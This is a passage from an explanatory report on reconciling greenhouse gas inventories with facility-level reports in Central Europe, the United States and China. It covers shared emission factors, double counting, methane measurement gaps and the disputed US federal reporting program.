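Nobody has yet explained the missing gas. The statistics also include anthracite and hard coal, averaging about 65 kt of CO2 a year, that do not appear in the plant reports for these categories. Neither difference could be traced to particular companies because the detailed data behind the national statistics were unavailable to the study.

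They suggest that the pandemic may have contributed to the larger gap in 2020 and 2021. Steelworks cut production in 2020, and the statistics may have included fuel that the works bought but did not burn. This is plausible for 2020 but less convincing for 2021. If the works had burned the leftover fuel in 2021, purchases should have fallen below consumption, narrowing the gap. Delays between buying and burning fuel also tend to cancel out over several years, but the inventory was higher in all six years.

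The 2019 average factor for coke, 128.5 tonnes of CO2 per TJ, is hard to explain chemically, because coke is mostly carbon and pure carbon emits only about 112 tonnes per TJ when it burns completely. It is worth asking the operators about this. The laboratory may have measured heat content and carbon content on different bases, for example one on wet coke and the other on dry. Such an error might not affect the reported emissions if the plant calculated them directly from carbon. The average fell to 103.3 in 2021, and the article doesn't explain why.

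Some of the agreement on natural gas is also weaker evidence than it looks. Plants that used laboratory analysis had an average emission factor of 58.9 in 2023, against 56.4 for all plants. If the other plants used a published standard value of about 55.5, close to the inventory's recent average, they burned roughly 70 percent of the gas. Their factor would then match the inventory's because they took it from there, and any error in it would appear in both the plant reports and the inventory.

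### Small plants, waste and transferred CO2

Other industries have gaps that Czech steel mostly does not. The simplest gap comes from plants outside the trading system. Combustion plants generally have to join only if their thermal capacity is above 20 megawatts, and governments can exclude some small emitters that would otherwise be covered. Eionet, the European Environment Agency's network with national institutions, notes that several countries have excluded small installations in the current trading period, which began in 2021, and warns that comparisons over time are meaningful only after adjusting for such changes.

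Small plants are numerous but emit little. According to a Council of the EU document, the trading system had 8,704 installations in 2024. The 4,872 classed as low emitters each emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, so together they emitted less than 122 million tonnes (Mt). The 567 largest each emitted at least 500,000 tonnes, or more than 283 Mt together. Excluding a few dozen small plants would therefore barely change the ratio for power stations or steel, but it could change the ratio considerably for food processing or paper, where small boilers burn a larger share of the fuel.

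The ratio for a whole country depends on the same choices. The German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt, 2025) made a preliminary calculation that the trading system covered about 43 percent of Germany's emissions in 2024. The figure excludes shipping and the plants that a change in German law had just brought into the system. Adding those plants will raise the percentage even if Germany's emissions stay the same.

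Waste causes a different problem, particularly in cement. A cement kiln may burn plastic, which contains fossil carbon, along with paper and wood, which contain biological carbon. An inventory's energy total includes only the fossil CO2. Suppose a kiln emits 200 kt of CO2 from this mixture. The operator's laboratory finds that 40 percent of the carbon is biological, so the operator reports 120 kt of fossil CO2. A compiler who assumes a national average of 30 percent arrives at 140 kt. The facility figure is then 86 percent of the inventory figure, even though both sides agree on how much waste the kiln burned. Heating limestone in the kiln releases more CO2, which belongs in a separate process row, so the plant's emissions must also be split between two categories.

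Transferred CO2 can push the ratio above 100 percent. Ammonia plants produce almost pure CO2, and fertilizer companies use some of it to make urea. Inventory compilers subtract this CO2 as recovered and count it later, when the fertilizer releases it on a field. The trading rules require the ammonia plant to count it as its own emission. If a plant produces 500 kt and sends 200 kt to a urea unit, 300 kt in the inventory's ammonia row and a verified figure of 500 kt are both correct, and the ratio is 167 percent.

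*Austria's Annual Greenhouse Gas Inventory 1990–2024* (Anderl, Buchmayr and colleagues, 2026) mentions only this last cause. The inventory generally agrees with plant reports, but an exception is the country's ammonia plant, where it treats part of the CO2 as recovered. The category is small, since Austria's whole chemical industry had process emissions of 525 kt in 2024, or 0.8 percent of the national total excluding land use.

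### When the inventory copies the plant reports

Austria publishes one short paragraph on its Annex XII comparison and sends the completed table to the European Commission as a separate file. Anderl and colleagues explain that the inventory uses trading-system reports as input data and that consistency is therefore "generally provided". In other words, the compilers see little to reconcile because most of the figures for these plants come from the same source.

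Fuel combustion in the energy industries and manufacturing, together with mineral, chemical and metal processes, produced 29.4 Mt in 2024, or 44 percent of Austrian emissions excluding land use. Some of that came from outside the emissions trading system, because the categories include small factories and construction machinery. Metal processes alone emitted 10 Mt, more than the 7.3 Mt from power stations, heating plants and refining in the energy industries category.

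For steel, according to Kočí and colleagues, Austrian compilers use a detailed carbon balance to divide verified emissions between fuel combustion and the steelmaking process. The balance covers the carbon that enters in coke, coal, natural gas, ore, limestone and scrap, and the carbon that leaves in by-products, slag and dust. For the parts of a site that generate electricity or make coke, the compilers use data from the national energy balance and directly from operators. This probably splits emissions between categories better than the Czech method does. The balance could also reveal that an operator had left out a large flow of carbon, but it would still add up if the operator understated both the coke coming in and the CO2 going out.

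A ratio near 100 percent then confirms that the compilers included the right plants, used the final version of each report and added the figures correctly. This check is useful because a missing plant or an old version of a report could easily distort the total. It does not show whether the steelworks weighed its coke correctly, and the inventory relies on the trading system's own verifiers for that.

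Copying need not be complete to hide most of an error. Let s be the share of a category's emissions for which the compiler copies plant reports, and suppose that every plant understates its emissions by a fraction u. If the compiler estimates the rest of the category independently and correctly, the gap between the ledgers is

visible gap = (1 − s) × u × true emissions.

If a category's true emissions are 100 kt and its plants understate them by 10 percent, the plants report 90 kt. If the inventory copies the plants' figures for 80 percent of the category and estimates the rest independently, its total is 92 kt, of which 72 kt is copied and 20 kt is estimated. The plants' total is then almost 98 percent of the inventory's, and an understatement of 10 kt appears as a gap of 2 kt. Compilers would probably accept a gap that small without asking questions.

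The Slovak result is harder to interpret because its compilers use verified reports as a check rather than as the main source. If each of the two estimates had an uncertainty of 5 percent, the figure for the Czech inventory, and their errors were independent, they would differ by 0.10 percent or less only about once in 45 comparisons. The uncertainty of a plant's carbon balance may be smaller than 5 percent, but the more likely explanation is that the same steelworks supplied many of the measurements for both estimates. The close match is good evidence that the compilers divided the plant's emissions among categories without losing or duplicating any, but much weaker evidence that the measurements are right.

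Austria's check on air pollutants has a similar weakness. Austria prepares its greenhouse gas and air pollution reports from one inventory, with the same activity data, so their national totals could hardly have differed by much. The totals for all four pollutants stay within the EU's 5 percent tolerance, and the remaining differences come from the rules for aviation and shipping.

### A comparison that found double counting

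The comparison was harder for fluorinated gases. Austria does not produce these gases, so the Austrian compilers estimate consumption mainly from data on a handful of large importers. Their inquiries showed that these importers did not supply the whole market, so they added an expert estimate for the rest, which included direct purchases by large users, online trade and illegal imports.

In 2018, the EU made the first large cut in its quota for these gases, and prices rose sharply. The estimate for sales by companies other than the main importers also rose sharply, and more Austrian companies began applying for a quota. The compilers had access to an EU registry that recorded how much companies, including the new applicants, placed on the market. Adding the new applicants' sales to the main importers' figures would have seemed the obvious correction.

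The compilers asked where the gas had gone and found that almost all of it had either left the country or been resold to the main importers, who had already included it in their figures. According to Anderl and colleagues, the Austrian quota market had become increasingly unclear by then, and the registry alone could not have clarified it. The compilers therefore left most of those sales out of the estimate. Anyone who estimates a country's AI chips from the records of importers and resellers could double-count chips in the same way.

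### Which figures are independent

A country can copy plant reports for some figures and use other sources for the rest. Czech compilers have used plant reports for the CO2 from limestone and dolomite in steelmaking since 2015, but they take the accompanying fuel figures from the statistical office. The next table sorts the main cases by how far the inventory figure could differ from a plant's report.

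| Inventory figure | Main source | Independent of the plant's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Czech steel, fuel combustion | National energy statistics | Mostly |
| Czech steel, carbon in coke and other process inputs | Carbon balance, with some operating data | Partly |
| Czech steel, limestone and dolomite | Trading-system reports | No |
| Slovak steelmaking | Producer questionnaires and a fuel database | Partly, since producers supply much of the data |
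| Austrian steel | Trading-system reports, with additions from the energy balance and operators | Mostly not |

Austria's fuel data must also pass the EU's comparison with energy statistics, and the two differ by no more than 2 percent. This gives some assurance about the national fuel total. The comparison is less useful for checking the steelworks, because an error at one site can be small relative to national fuel consumption and the inventory already takes some of its steel data from the energy balance.

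The most independent figures in the table also have the large unexplained gap. Kočí and colleagues want to close it by comparing individual plants, getting details from the statistical office and adding two other national databases on fuel and pollution. They note that categories agree much better in neighbouring countries that talk directly to operators. They eventually plan to use a more detailed method in the inventory, probably with trading-system data, but the comparison has not yet led them to correct any published total.

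The change would probably make the Czech inventory more accurate, but it would also remove most of the gap, even if no one had explained the extra natural gas in the statistics. Czech compilers could keep the check by continuing to calculate the old estimate from energy statistics and publishing it beside the new one. This would take relatively little work, since the statistical office already collects the data.

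## The United States: two federal ledgers and the methane measurements that disagreed

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept two federal emissions ledgers for the United States. It compiled the national inventory for the UN climate convention, mainly from national statistics such as fuel consumption. Since 2010 it has also run the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects yearly reports from large plants and from companies that supply fuels and industrial gases. The program does not cap emissions or issue allowances, so an American operator has less to gain from a false report than a European one. Honest reports can still be wrong, and scientists measuring methane around oil and gas sites have found far higher emissions than the inventory lists.

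The future of both ledgers is now in doubt. The EPA missed the April deadlines for its 2025 and 2026 inventories. It has also proposed ending most facility reporting, but had not finalized the proposal by late October 2026.

### Who has to report

Plants, suppliers, and sites that inject CO2 underground report data each year, according to the EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The program's general threshold is 25,000 tonnes, roughly the emissions from burning 136 rail cars of coal, but some industries, including cement and aluminium, must report however much they emit.

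The EPA's rules also let a facility stop reporting once its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tonnes for five years or below 15,000 tonnes for three. A factory that drops from 26,000 to 14,000 tonnes and stays there can leave the program after three years. The program's total then falls by 14,000 tonnes, although the factory emits as much as it did the year before. Anyone comparing the program's totals over time has to adjust for these departures.

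Unlike plants, suppliers report the greenhouse gases that their products would emit when burned or released. A refinery, for example, reports the CO2 that motorists will emit from its gasoline. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), a notice from a compliance company, explains that suppliers fall under the program if these emissions would reach at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Some suppliers report for the whole company instead of for each site, so an analyst cannot assign their figures to a place.

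### What the 85–90 percent includes

The reports for 2023 covered approximately 85–90 percent of US emissions, according to the EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*, a web page that compares the two ledgers. Reports from plants alone could not cover that share. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), in *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, an unofficial inventory from the University of Maryland, found that transport overtook electric power as the largest source of US emissions in 2017. Drivers and households with gas boilers do not file reports, and their emissions are covered only because the companies that sold the fuel reported it.

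Germany's emissions trading authority put its own system's coverage at 43 percent, but that figure counts only plants, so it doesn't show that the American program misses much less. The 10–15 percent that the American program misses is also a large amount, 620–930 million tonnes (Mt) a year out of US emissions of about 6,200 Mt before subtracting what forests and soils absorb. It includes emissions from farms, which don't have to report.

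The two kinds of report overlap, so their sum is not a measure of emissions. Suppose a gas supplier sells gas that will emit 10 Mt of CO2. A power station burns some of it and reports 6 Mt. Homes burn the rest. The supplier and the power station together report 16 Mt, but only 10 Mt enters the air. The correct calculation is

covered emissions = plant emissions + emissions from supplied products − emissions in both,

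or 6 + 10 − 6 = 10 Mt. In practice the last term is hard to calculate, because fuel passes through pipelines and traders and a plant may not know whose gas it burned. An analyst can avoid the problem by using the suppliers' reports alone for CO2 from fuel, which comes close to the reference approach. Using the plants' reports alone also avoids it, but leaves out cars and homes.

A refinery reports both the CO2 from its own furnaces and the CO2 its gasoline and diesel will release when burned. These amounts come from different carbon atoms, so adding them doesn't count anything twice. Double counting occurs when a factory burns some of the diesel and reports the same CO2 again.

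### Cement and glass in numbers

Even with suppliers excluded, an industry's plant reports can differ greatly from its inventory figure. The EPA fact sheet *GHG Emissions by Industry* gives reasons for these mismatches but no totals by industry. The table below applies its reasons to cement and glass. The 2023 inventory figures come from Desai and colleagues, and the plant figures are invented.

| Step | Cement (Mt CO2) | Glass (Mt CO2) |
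|---|---|---|
| Plant reports | 66.0 | 7.0 |
| Definition: remove CO2 from burning fuel | −25.8 | −5.5 |
| Threshold: add plants that do not report | 0 | +0.2 |
| Adjusted plant total | 40.2 | 1.7 |
| Inventory, process emissions only | 40.6 | 1.8 |
| Left over, including differences of method | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both industries, the largest adjustment comes from a difference in definitions. The program's published industry totals combine a cement kiln's fuel CO2 with the CO2 from heated limestone, while the inventory lists only the limestone CO2 under cement. The inventory counts the fuel CO2 in its energy chapter with the rest of industry, because national fuel statistics often don't identify which industry burned the fuel. Before any adjustment, the invented cement plants report 163 percent of the inventory figure and the glassworks 389 percent, even though neither source contains an error.

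The threshold makes no difference for cement, since every plant reports. The EPA says many glass facilities fall below 25,000 tonnes. The 0.2 Mt for small glassworks would have to come from a separate estimate. It is larger than the 0.1 Mt left over, so a modest error in that estimate could create or remove the whole remainder.

The remaining 0.4 Mt gap for cement could come from the calculation method. Compilers can multiply the production of clinker, the lumps that come out of the kiln, by a factor based on its lime content. If clinker is 65 percent lime, as is usually assumed, each tonne releases 0.65 × 44/56 ≈ 0.51 tonnes of CO2. The gap is 1 percent of the inventory figure, so an actual lime content of about 64.4 percent would explain it.

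That conclusion would be rash, though, because some cement plants measure CO2 in the stack, where gas from the fuel and gas from the limestone have already mixed, and the EPA says it may not be possible to separate them afterwards. A 5 percent error in the 25.8 Mt for fuel would be 1.3 Mt, three times the gap to be explained.

Method matters more in other industries. The EPA says the inventory's international default factors may differ from the factors that plants use in the nitric acid, lead, ferroalloy and petrochemical industries. Refineries and paper mills have a further problem because they burn fuels that do not fit the standard categories in national energy statistics.

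### How plant reports improved the inventory

Nitric acid shows why an inventory compiler would want plant data. Making the acid releases nitrous oxide, but some plants destroy most of it before it reaches the air. If two plants each make 100,000 tonnes of acid, a compiler using a factor of 8 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid would estimate 800 tonnes of emissions from each, or 1,600 in total. But if one plant has equipment that destroys 90 percent of the gas, the real total is 880 tonnes. The compiler can learn about that equipment from a plant report, but not from national production statistics.

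For its inventory covering 1990 to 2021, the EPA listed 25 source categories in which it used facility data. In 21 of them, it used emissions, emission factors or activity data from the facility reports to build the estimate. In five of those 21, including cement and natural gas systems, it also used the reports to check the estimate. In the other four categories (lead, substitutes for ozone-depleting gases, industrial landfills and industrial wastewater), it used the reports only as a check. As in Austria, agreement in the five categories that used the reports for both purposes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate and the check share a source.

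The reports also let the EPA divide the national estimate for industrial fuel among refineries, metal producers and chemical plants. Some plant data are commercial secrets, so the agency published totals only when they met its criteria for hiding individual companies' figures.

Plant reports gave the EPA better data, but the first ones cover 2010 or 2011, and the inventory starts in 1990. If the EPA had switched methods in 2010 without revising the earlier years, the inventory could have shown a rise or fall that never happened, so the EPA recalculated those years.

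One standard technique uses a year for which both methods have estimates. If the old method gives 10 Mt for 2010 and the plant reports give 8 Mt, the compiler multiplies every earlier estimate by 0.8, so 15 Mt for 1990 becomes 12 Mt. This makes the trend consistent, but it assumes that the old method was wrong by the same proportion for twenty years, which is doubtful where plants installed new equipment in the meantime.

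### Measuring methane from oil and gas

Plant reports did less to correct the estimate for methane, the main component of natural gas. Most of the methane that escapes from oil and gas sites never passes through a meter. It comes from worn seals, open tank hatches, unlit flares and devices that vent gas in normal operation. The traditional method is to count each type of equipment and multiply the count by an emission factor, which engineers derived from measurements on a sample.

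*Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) tested this estimate for 2015 using whole-site measurements. For production, the team used measurements from downwind of about 400 well pads in six regions. A downwind instrument detects methane from the entire pad, including leaks missing from equipment lists. The team scaled the results up to the whole country and added estimates for the rest of the supply chain, from gathering stations to local pipes.

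The site-based estimates agreed, within the uncertainties of both methods, with aircraft measurements in regions that produced about 30 percent of US gas. Researchers can calculate how much methane a region adds by using an aircraft to measure the gas upwind and downwind of it.

Alvarez and colleagues estimated a national total of 13 Mt of methane, or 2.3 percent of the gas produced, compared with 8.1 Mt in the EPA's inventory. Production sites accounted for most of the gap, with 7.6 Mt in the study and 3.5 Mt in the inventory. The researchers thought the likely reason was that inventory methods miss emissions during abnormal conditions, such as a tank venting through a hatch that should be shut.

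A more recent estimate is also well above the inventory. *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions from the US oil and gas sector* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses site measurements from instruments sensitive enough to detect small leaks. It estimates emissions of 14.6 Mt for 2021, with a 95 percent range of 12.7 to 16.8 Mt. The inventory had roughly 8 Mt for that year, even though it also covered local distribution, which the study left out.

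About 70 percent of the methane in the study's total came from sites emitting less than 100 kg an hour, so repairing the few largest leaks would leave most of the emissions in place.

Scientists at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group that campaigns for methane cuts, led both studies, so readers may want confirmation from elsewhere. A team led from Stanford University (Sherwin et al., 2024) used nearly a million aerial site measurements in six regions and estimated emissions at about three times the government figure. Those regions are not a random sample of the country, so the factor of three is less certain than the finding that the inventory is too low.

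Inventories convert methane to CO2 equivalent by multiplying by 28, so the 4.9 Mt of methane that Alvarez and colleagues found missing equals 137 Mt of CO2 equivalent, or 2.2 percent of recent US emissions. Desai and colleagues give the uncertainty of the US total as 2 percent below to 4 percent above, a range taken from the EPA's earlier analysis. An inventory can therefore understate a source by more than a third and still have a national total within its stated range.

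### How a shared factor hides an error

Comparing the two federal ledgers would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Suppose the country has 100,000 identical gas-driven devices, 60,000 of them at facilities that report. The reporting rules and the inventory both use a factor of 1 tonne of methane per device per year, but each device actually emits 1.6 tonnes.

| | Devices | Estimate (t) | True emissions (t) |
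|---|---|---|---|
| Facility reports | 60,000 | 60,000 | 96,000 |
| Sites outside coverage | 40,000 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| National inventory | 100,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

The reconciliation is perfect. Facility reports plus sites outside coverage equal the inventory, and the residual is zero. Both ledgers are also 37.5 percent too low. In general, with N devices in the country, n of them at reporting facilities, and a common factor f,

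residual = N × f − n × f − (N − n) × f = 0.

This is true for any value of f, so the comparison can reveal a missing facility or a wrong device count but cannot test the factor. This can happen even if nobody copies anyone else's total, and an auditor who checked every count would find them all correct.

The actual ledgers were more complicated, since operators measured some sources and the inventory also used other studies. But the two were far from independent, because the EPA took factors and activity data for natural gas systems from the facility reports, and the reporting rules prescribed default factors for many kinds of equipment.

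Factors for leaks are also unusually hard to get right. Imagine 1,000 sites, of which 990 emit 1 kg an hour and 10 emit 200 kg. The true average is 2.99 kg. An engineer who measures 30 sites at random has a 74 percent chance of missing all ten large emitters, and would then set the factor at 1 kg, a third of the true value. Otherwise, the factor would usually be much too high. If operators choose which sites the engineer can measure, the factor is even more likely to be too low.

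A compute treaty could make the same mistake with utilization. Suppose it requires both developers and inspectors to assume that chips do useful work at 40 percent of peak speed. The run on 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours would appear in both the declaration and the inspectors' calculation as 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. If engineers had raised utilization to 50 percent, the true figure would be 1.8 × 10^25, but the declaration and the calculation would still match. The national chip total wouldn't reveal the error either, because it doesn't measure how well a developer used the chips. Inspectors would have to measure utilization on real training runs from time to time.

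### The compilers' reply

The EPA responded to the methane studies in its later inventories by distinguishing between studies of particular equipment, which can directly improve an emission factor, and studies of methane in the atmosphere, which indicate generally whether an estimate is too high or too low. A compiler who learns from aircraft measurements that a region emits twice the expected amount still does not know which row of the inventory to change. The methane may also come from cattle or landfills, and a flight on one afternoon may coincide with maintenance that releases a lot of gas.

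The last objection applies most strongly to a single flight and much less to campaigns in many regions over several years, nearly all of which found that the inventory was too low. The site measurements also partly address the first objection, since they show that most of the gap is at production sites. They don't show how much the compiler should add for each valve or tank.

The EPA revised its methods by using new field measurements for gathering stations, adding emissions from large well blowouts, and counting leaks from pipes and appliances behind customers' meters. Some revisions lowered other parts of the estimate, and the total stayed near 8 Mt. The agency could have added a single correction for the difference between its total and the atmospheric estimates. That would probably have made the total more accurate, but nobody could have said which operators were responsible for the extra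 methane.

In 2024, the EPA changed the facility reports as well. New rules required operators to report individual releases of at least 100 kg of methane an hour and let them use measurements instead of default factors in more cases. This was a sensible response to the finding about abnormal conditions. But if Williams and colleagues are right about small sources, most methane would still have been counted using ordinary factors and measurements. Most of the changes applied from the 2025 reporting year, and the EPA has twice postponed the reports for that year.

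### The proposal to end facility reporting

On 16 September 2025, the EPA proposed to remove 46 of the program's 47 source categories, starting with emissions in 2025. In the remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, local gas distributors would permanently stop reporting, and the other nine segments would not have to report until the 2034 reporting year.

E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026) explains that petroleum received special treatment because Congress had mandated its reporting in a 2022 climate law. The article says a 2025 law already put this reporting on hold until 2034, but the EPA's February 2026 rule describes the suspension as still only a proposal.

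That rule moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The EPA said it expected to finish the larger decision by July, but it did not. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) describes a second extension, issued on 14 October, which moved the deadline to 10 March 2027. The EPA said it needed more time for the roughly 50,000 comments on its proposal and that its online reporting system was not ready. It issued the extension without first asking for public comment, and EDF and another environmental group challenged it in court eight days later.

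Facilities are therefore still legally required to report. Their 2025 data are due on 10 March 2027 and their 2026 data three weeks later, on 31 March. EPA head Lee Zeldin reportedly indicated in October that the agency had not decided the scope of a final rule.

Some of the companies that would be freed from reporting have asked the EPA to keep the program. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), they told the agency that the data help them comply with foreign laws and show customers that their products are low in carbon. Senators from both parties also urged the EPA to withdraw the proposal, partly because of its effect on investment in carbon capture.

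### The missing national inventories

The national inventory stopped more abruptly. The EPA had finished the 2025 edition but did not submit it to the United Nations that April. EDF obtained the finished report through a freedom of information request and posted it online, according to its article *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026). Waste Dive, a trade publication, reported that the EPA released some chapters separately, including the one on waste. No 2026 edition appeared by that year's deadline of 15 April, and Lyon wrote that the agency seemed not to have begun work on it. The United States is also leaving the climate convention, effective February 2027.

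The University of Maryland published an inventory on the day of the 2026 deadline. The inventory uses the EPA's methods and puts US emissions in 2024 at 6,205 Mt before subtracting what land absorbs, almost the same as in 2023. Its compilers state that it is not an official submission, and several of them had to replace missing government inputs.

### What disappears with the plant reports

Desai and colleagues could still get federal fuel statistics, but they had to use substitutes where facility data for 2024 were unavailable. The effects are visible in several industries.

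| Process emissions | 2023 (Mt CO2 eq.) | 2024 (Mt CO2 eq.) | Treatment of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 40.6 | 37.2 | New source for clinker production |
| Lime | 11.5 | 10.8 | Alternative source for lime production |
| Ammonia | 12.2 | 14.4 | Ratio from earlier plant reports and an alternative source |
| Nitric acid | 8.3 | 8.3 | No change of method listed |
| Adipic acid | 1.2 | 1.2 | No change of method listed |

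Cement emissions fell by 8 percent and ammonia emissions rose by 18 percent in the same year that their data sources changed. Part of each change may be real, but a reader cannot tell how much. An inventory compiler with plant reports for 2024 could find out by running the old and new methods side by side.

The figures for the two acids may be identical because emissions were stable, or because a compiler carried the 2023 values forward. Carrying them forward would be risky for adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, whose emissions fell from 6.6 Mt in 2021 to 2.1 Mt in 2022. If one plant's control equipment broke down, emissions could rise again by millions of tonnes without any change in national production statistics.

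The estimate of CO2 from fuel would be least affected, because compilers can still calculate it from fuel supply and many power stations also report under separate air pollution rules. Estimates of methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases would be worse affected.

State programs could preserve some of the plant data, but at least nine of them draw on the federal rules, and a repeal would damage some of these programs. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities cite the federal measurement methods without specifying a version, so the requirements could become obsolete if the EPA deleted the methods. California cites versions with specific dates, which protects its program. Colorado used the EPA's online system to collect its data and had to develop its own forms when the system was not ready for 2025 emissions.

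States also set their own thresholds and deadlines. From 2027, Washington will lower its reporting threshold for electricity companies from 10,000 tonnes to any emissions above zero. New York has adopted a new program but will not enforce its first deadline until the end of 2027. Adding up state reports would not give a national total, because plants in many states would be missing and the rest would report under rules that differ by state.

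For oil and gas, the proposed suspension would leave no federal reports for 2025 through 2033. Aircraft and satellites could still show that a region emitted more methane than the inventory estimated. But without operators' figures to compare with the measurements, researchers would have no good way to find out whether the operators had missed leaks, counted too few devices or used an emission factor that was too low.

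## China: national and provincial statistics that differed by a gigatonne

Every year, China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) publishes an energy balance sheet for the whole country and one for each province. Each sheet lists how much of each fuel the territory produced, traded, converted and burned. The provincial sheets should add up to the national one, but for 2010 their total exceeded it by enough fuel to emit 1.4 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2, about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

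The choice between the two sets of statistics mattered because China did not compile a full inventory every year. *China CO2 emission accounts 2016–2017* (Shan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the government had estimated its total greenhouse gas emissions only for 1994, 2005, 2010, 2012 and 2014. For other years, researchers calculated emissions from the energy statistics, and the result depended on whether they used the national or provincial balance sheets.

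### One method, two totals

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated emissions for 1997 to 2010 from the national balance sheets and again from those of 30 provinces. Both times they multiplied the quantities of 18 types of fuel by the same emission factors and added CO2 from cement. Using the same factors everywhere ignored regional differences in coal quality, which made each total less accurate, but it meant that the totals could differ only because the recorded quantities differed.

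In 1997 the two totals were 29 million tonnes (Mt) apart. The gap grew to 382 Mt in 2003, shrank to 257 Mt in 2004 and widened to 1,391 Mt in 2010, when the national statistics gave 7,693 Mt and the provincial ones 9,084 Mt. The national total grew by an average of 7.5 percent a year and the provincial total by 8.5 percent.

Coal accounted for 989 Mt of the 2010 gap, petroleum for 172 Mt, natural gas for 33 Mt, and other fuels such as coke-oven gas for 197 Mt. In its yearbook, the NBS attributed the mismatch in energy use to different factors for converting fuels into a standard energy unit. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing raw coal in tonnes, which need no conversion. The provinces reported 3,910 Mt and the national sheet showed 3,163 Mt, so conversion factors could not fully explain the mismatch.

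Coal washing (which removes rock and dirt) and manufacturing each accounted for 37 percent of the difference in raw coal, heating plants for 14 percent, and power stations for only 2 percent. Shan and colleagues point out that washing emits almost no CO2 because the carbon passes into the washed coal. That part of the difference affects emissions only if someone later burns the extra coal.

The provinces that produced the gap are harder to identify, because the national sheet has no provincial rows to compare with each province's own figures. Guan and colleagues point to poorer regions where small mines and coal-washing plants were multiplying. Between 2005 and 2010, washed coal output grew by 22 percent a year in western China, compared with 10 percent in the east.

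### Missing mines, double counting and incentives

Large companies had established procedures for reporting energy use, but many small ones had neither records nor trained staff. Small firms produced 31 percent of China's coal in 2009. The government had ordered many small mines to close in the late 1990s, but some reopened or moved. Unearthed's *How China produced more coal than it thought in 2013* notes that mines that defied these orders did not report their output for official statistics. Omitting such mines would make a national coal total too low, much as omitting smuggled AI chips would make a national compute total too low.

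Trade between provinces could make the provincial sum too high. Leaving aside changes in stocks,

sum of provincial consumption = production + net imports from abroad + (recorded purchases from other provinces − recorded sales to other provinces).

The term in brackets should be zero, because every purchase from another province is also a sale by that province. In *Variations of China's emission estimates*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2017) cite earlier work showing that recorded purchases of coal exceeded recorded sales. They also think that more than one province sometimes reported the same activity, for example when companies operated across a provincial border.

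But unrecorded mines can produce the same imbalance. If an unrecorded mine sells 10 Mt of coal to a power station in the next province, only the buyer's province records the sale. The term in brackets is then 10 Mt, but the provincial sum is right and the production figure is too low. A statistician therefore can't tell from the imbalance alone which total to correct. Hong and colleagues think missing production explains part of the imbalance before 2008 and that double counting probably became more important later.

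Local officials also had reasons both to overstate and to understate energy use. Their careers depended on economic growth, and the provinces' combined GDP in 2010 was about 9 percent above the national figure. Guan and colleagues argue that local officials inflated energy use to match the inflated GDP. Their evidence is that the provincial and national figures for steel, pig iron and cement differed by only 2 to 3 percent. These industries' output was therefore not high enough to account for the extra coal, although other industries could have burned some of it.

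A national target to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20 percent between 2006 and 2010 gave officials a reason to understate coal consumption. Unearthed reported that many provinces and localities were missing their energy targets around 2010 to 2012 and altered their figures to satisfy the central government. Hong and colleagues also found provinces where recorded supply and consumption matched exactly, a warning sign under the IPCC guidelines.

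### The revisions moved towards the provincial total

China conducts a national economic census about every five years, and in principle it covers every business in industry and services. The first three censuses collected data for 2004, 2008 and 2013. After each one, the NBS raised its earlier national figures for coal, bringing them closer to the sum of the provincial figures.

The third revision was the largest. It raised coal consumption for 2012 from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes, according to an AFP report carried by Rappler that compared two editions of the statistical yearbook. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, put the provincial sum for that year 24 percent above the original national figure, which makes it about 4.4 billion tonnes. The revision therefore closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. It also added 925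 million tonnes of CO2 to the estimate for 2013 and 7.6 billion tonnes to the total for 2000 to 2013, nearly all of it from coal.

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2010 with the revised national data and found a gap of 548 Mt, less than half of what Guan and colleagues had reported. For 2013 the two sets of statistics almost agreed on total energy use, partly because the provincial statistics had changed. CO2 calculated from provincial data fell by 2.1 percent that year while the economy grew by 7.7 percent. Hong and colleagues think the provinces had probably begun to use the census results for 2013 without revising earlier years, which would have created an artificial fall.

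The provincial total was therefore probably closer to the truth than the original national one, but still too high. Liu, Guan and colleagues reached a similar result in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (2015), before the NBS published the third revision. They calculated energy use with the reference approach, and their total for 1997 to 2012 was 10 percent above the national statistics and 4 percent below the provincial ones. Their production data also came from official sources, so this was not a fully independent test.

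The revised figures also have weaknesses. The 2013 census collected data for only one year, and Korsbakken and colleagues explain that the NBS extrapolated the new information to earlier years. The 548 Mt gap for 2010 therefore depends partly on an assumption about how many small consumers a census would have found in 2010. The NBS did not explain why the revision was so large.

The revision also closed a gap between coal supply and recorded use. According to David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted by NRDC, an American environmental group, this unexplained coal had risen from 55 Mt in 2009 to 274 Mt in 2012 and was one reason for the detailed census work on energy. The IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* reports that the revised balances assigned most of it to industry. For 2013, supply and use differed by only 0.1 percent.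 The census may have found the factories that burned the coal, but if statisticians assigned some of it to industry just to make the totals balance, the close match is weak evidence that the revised figures are accurate.

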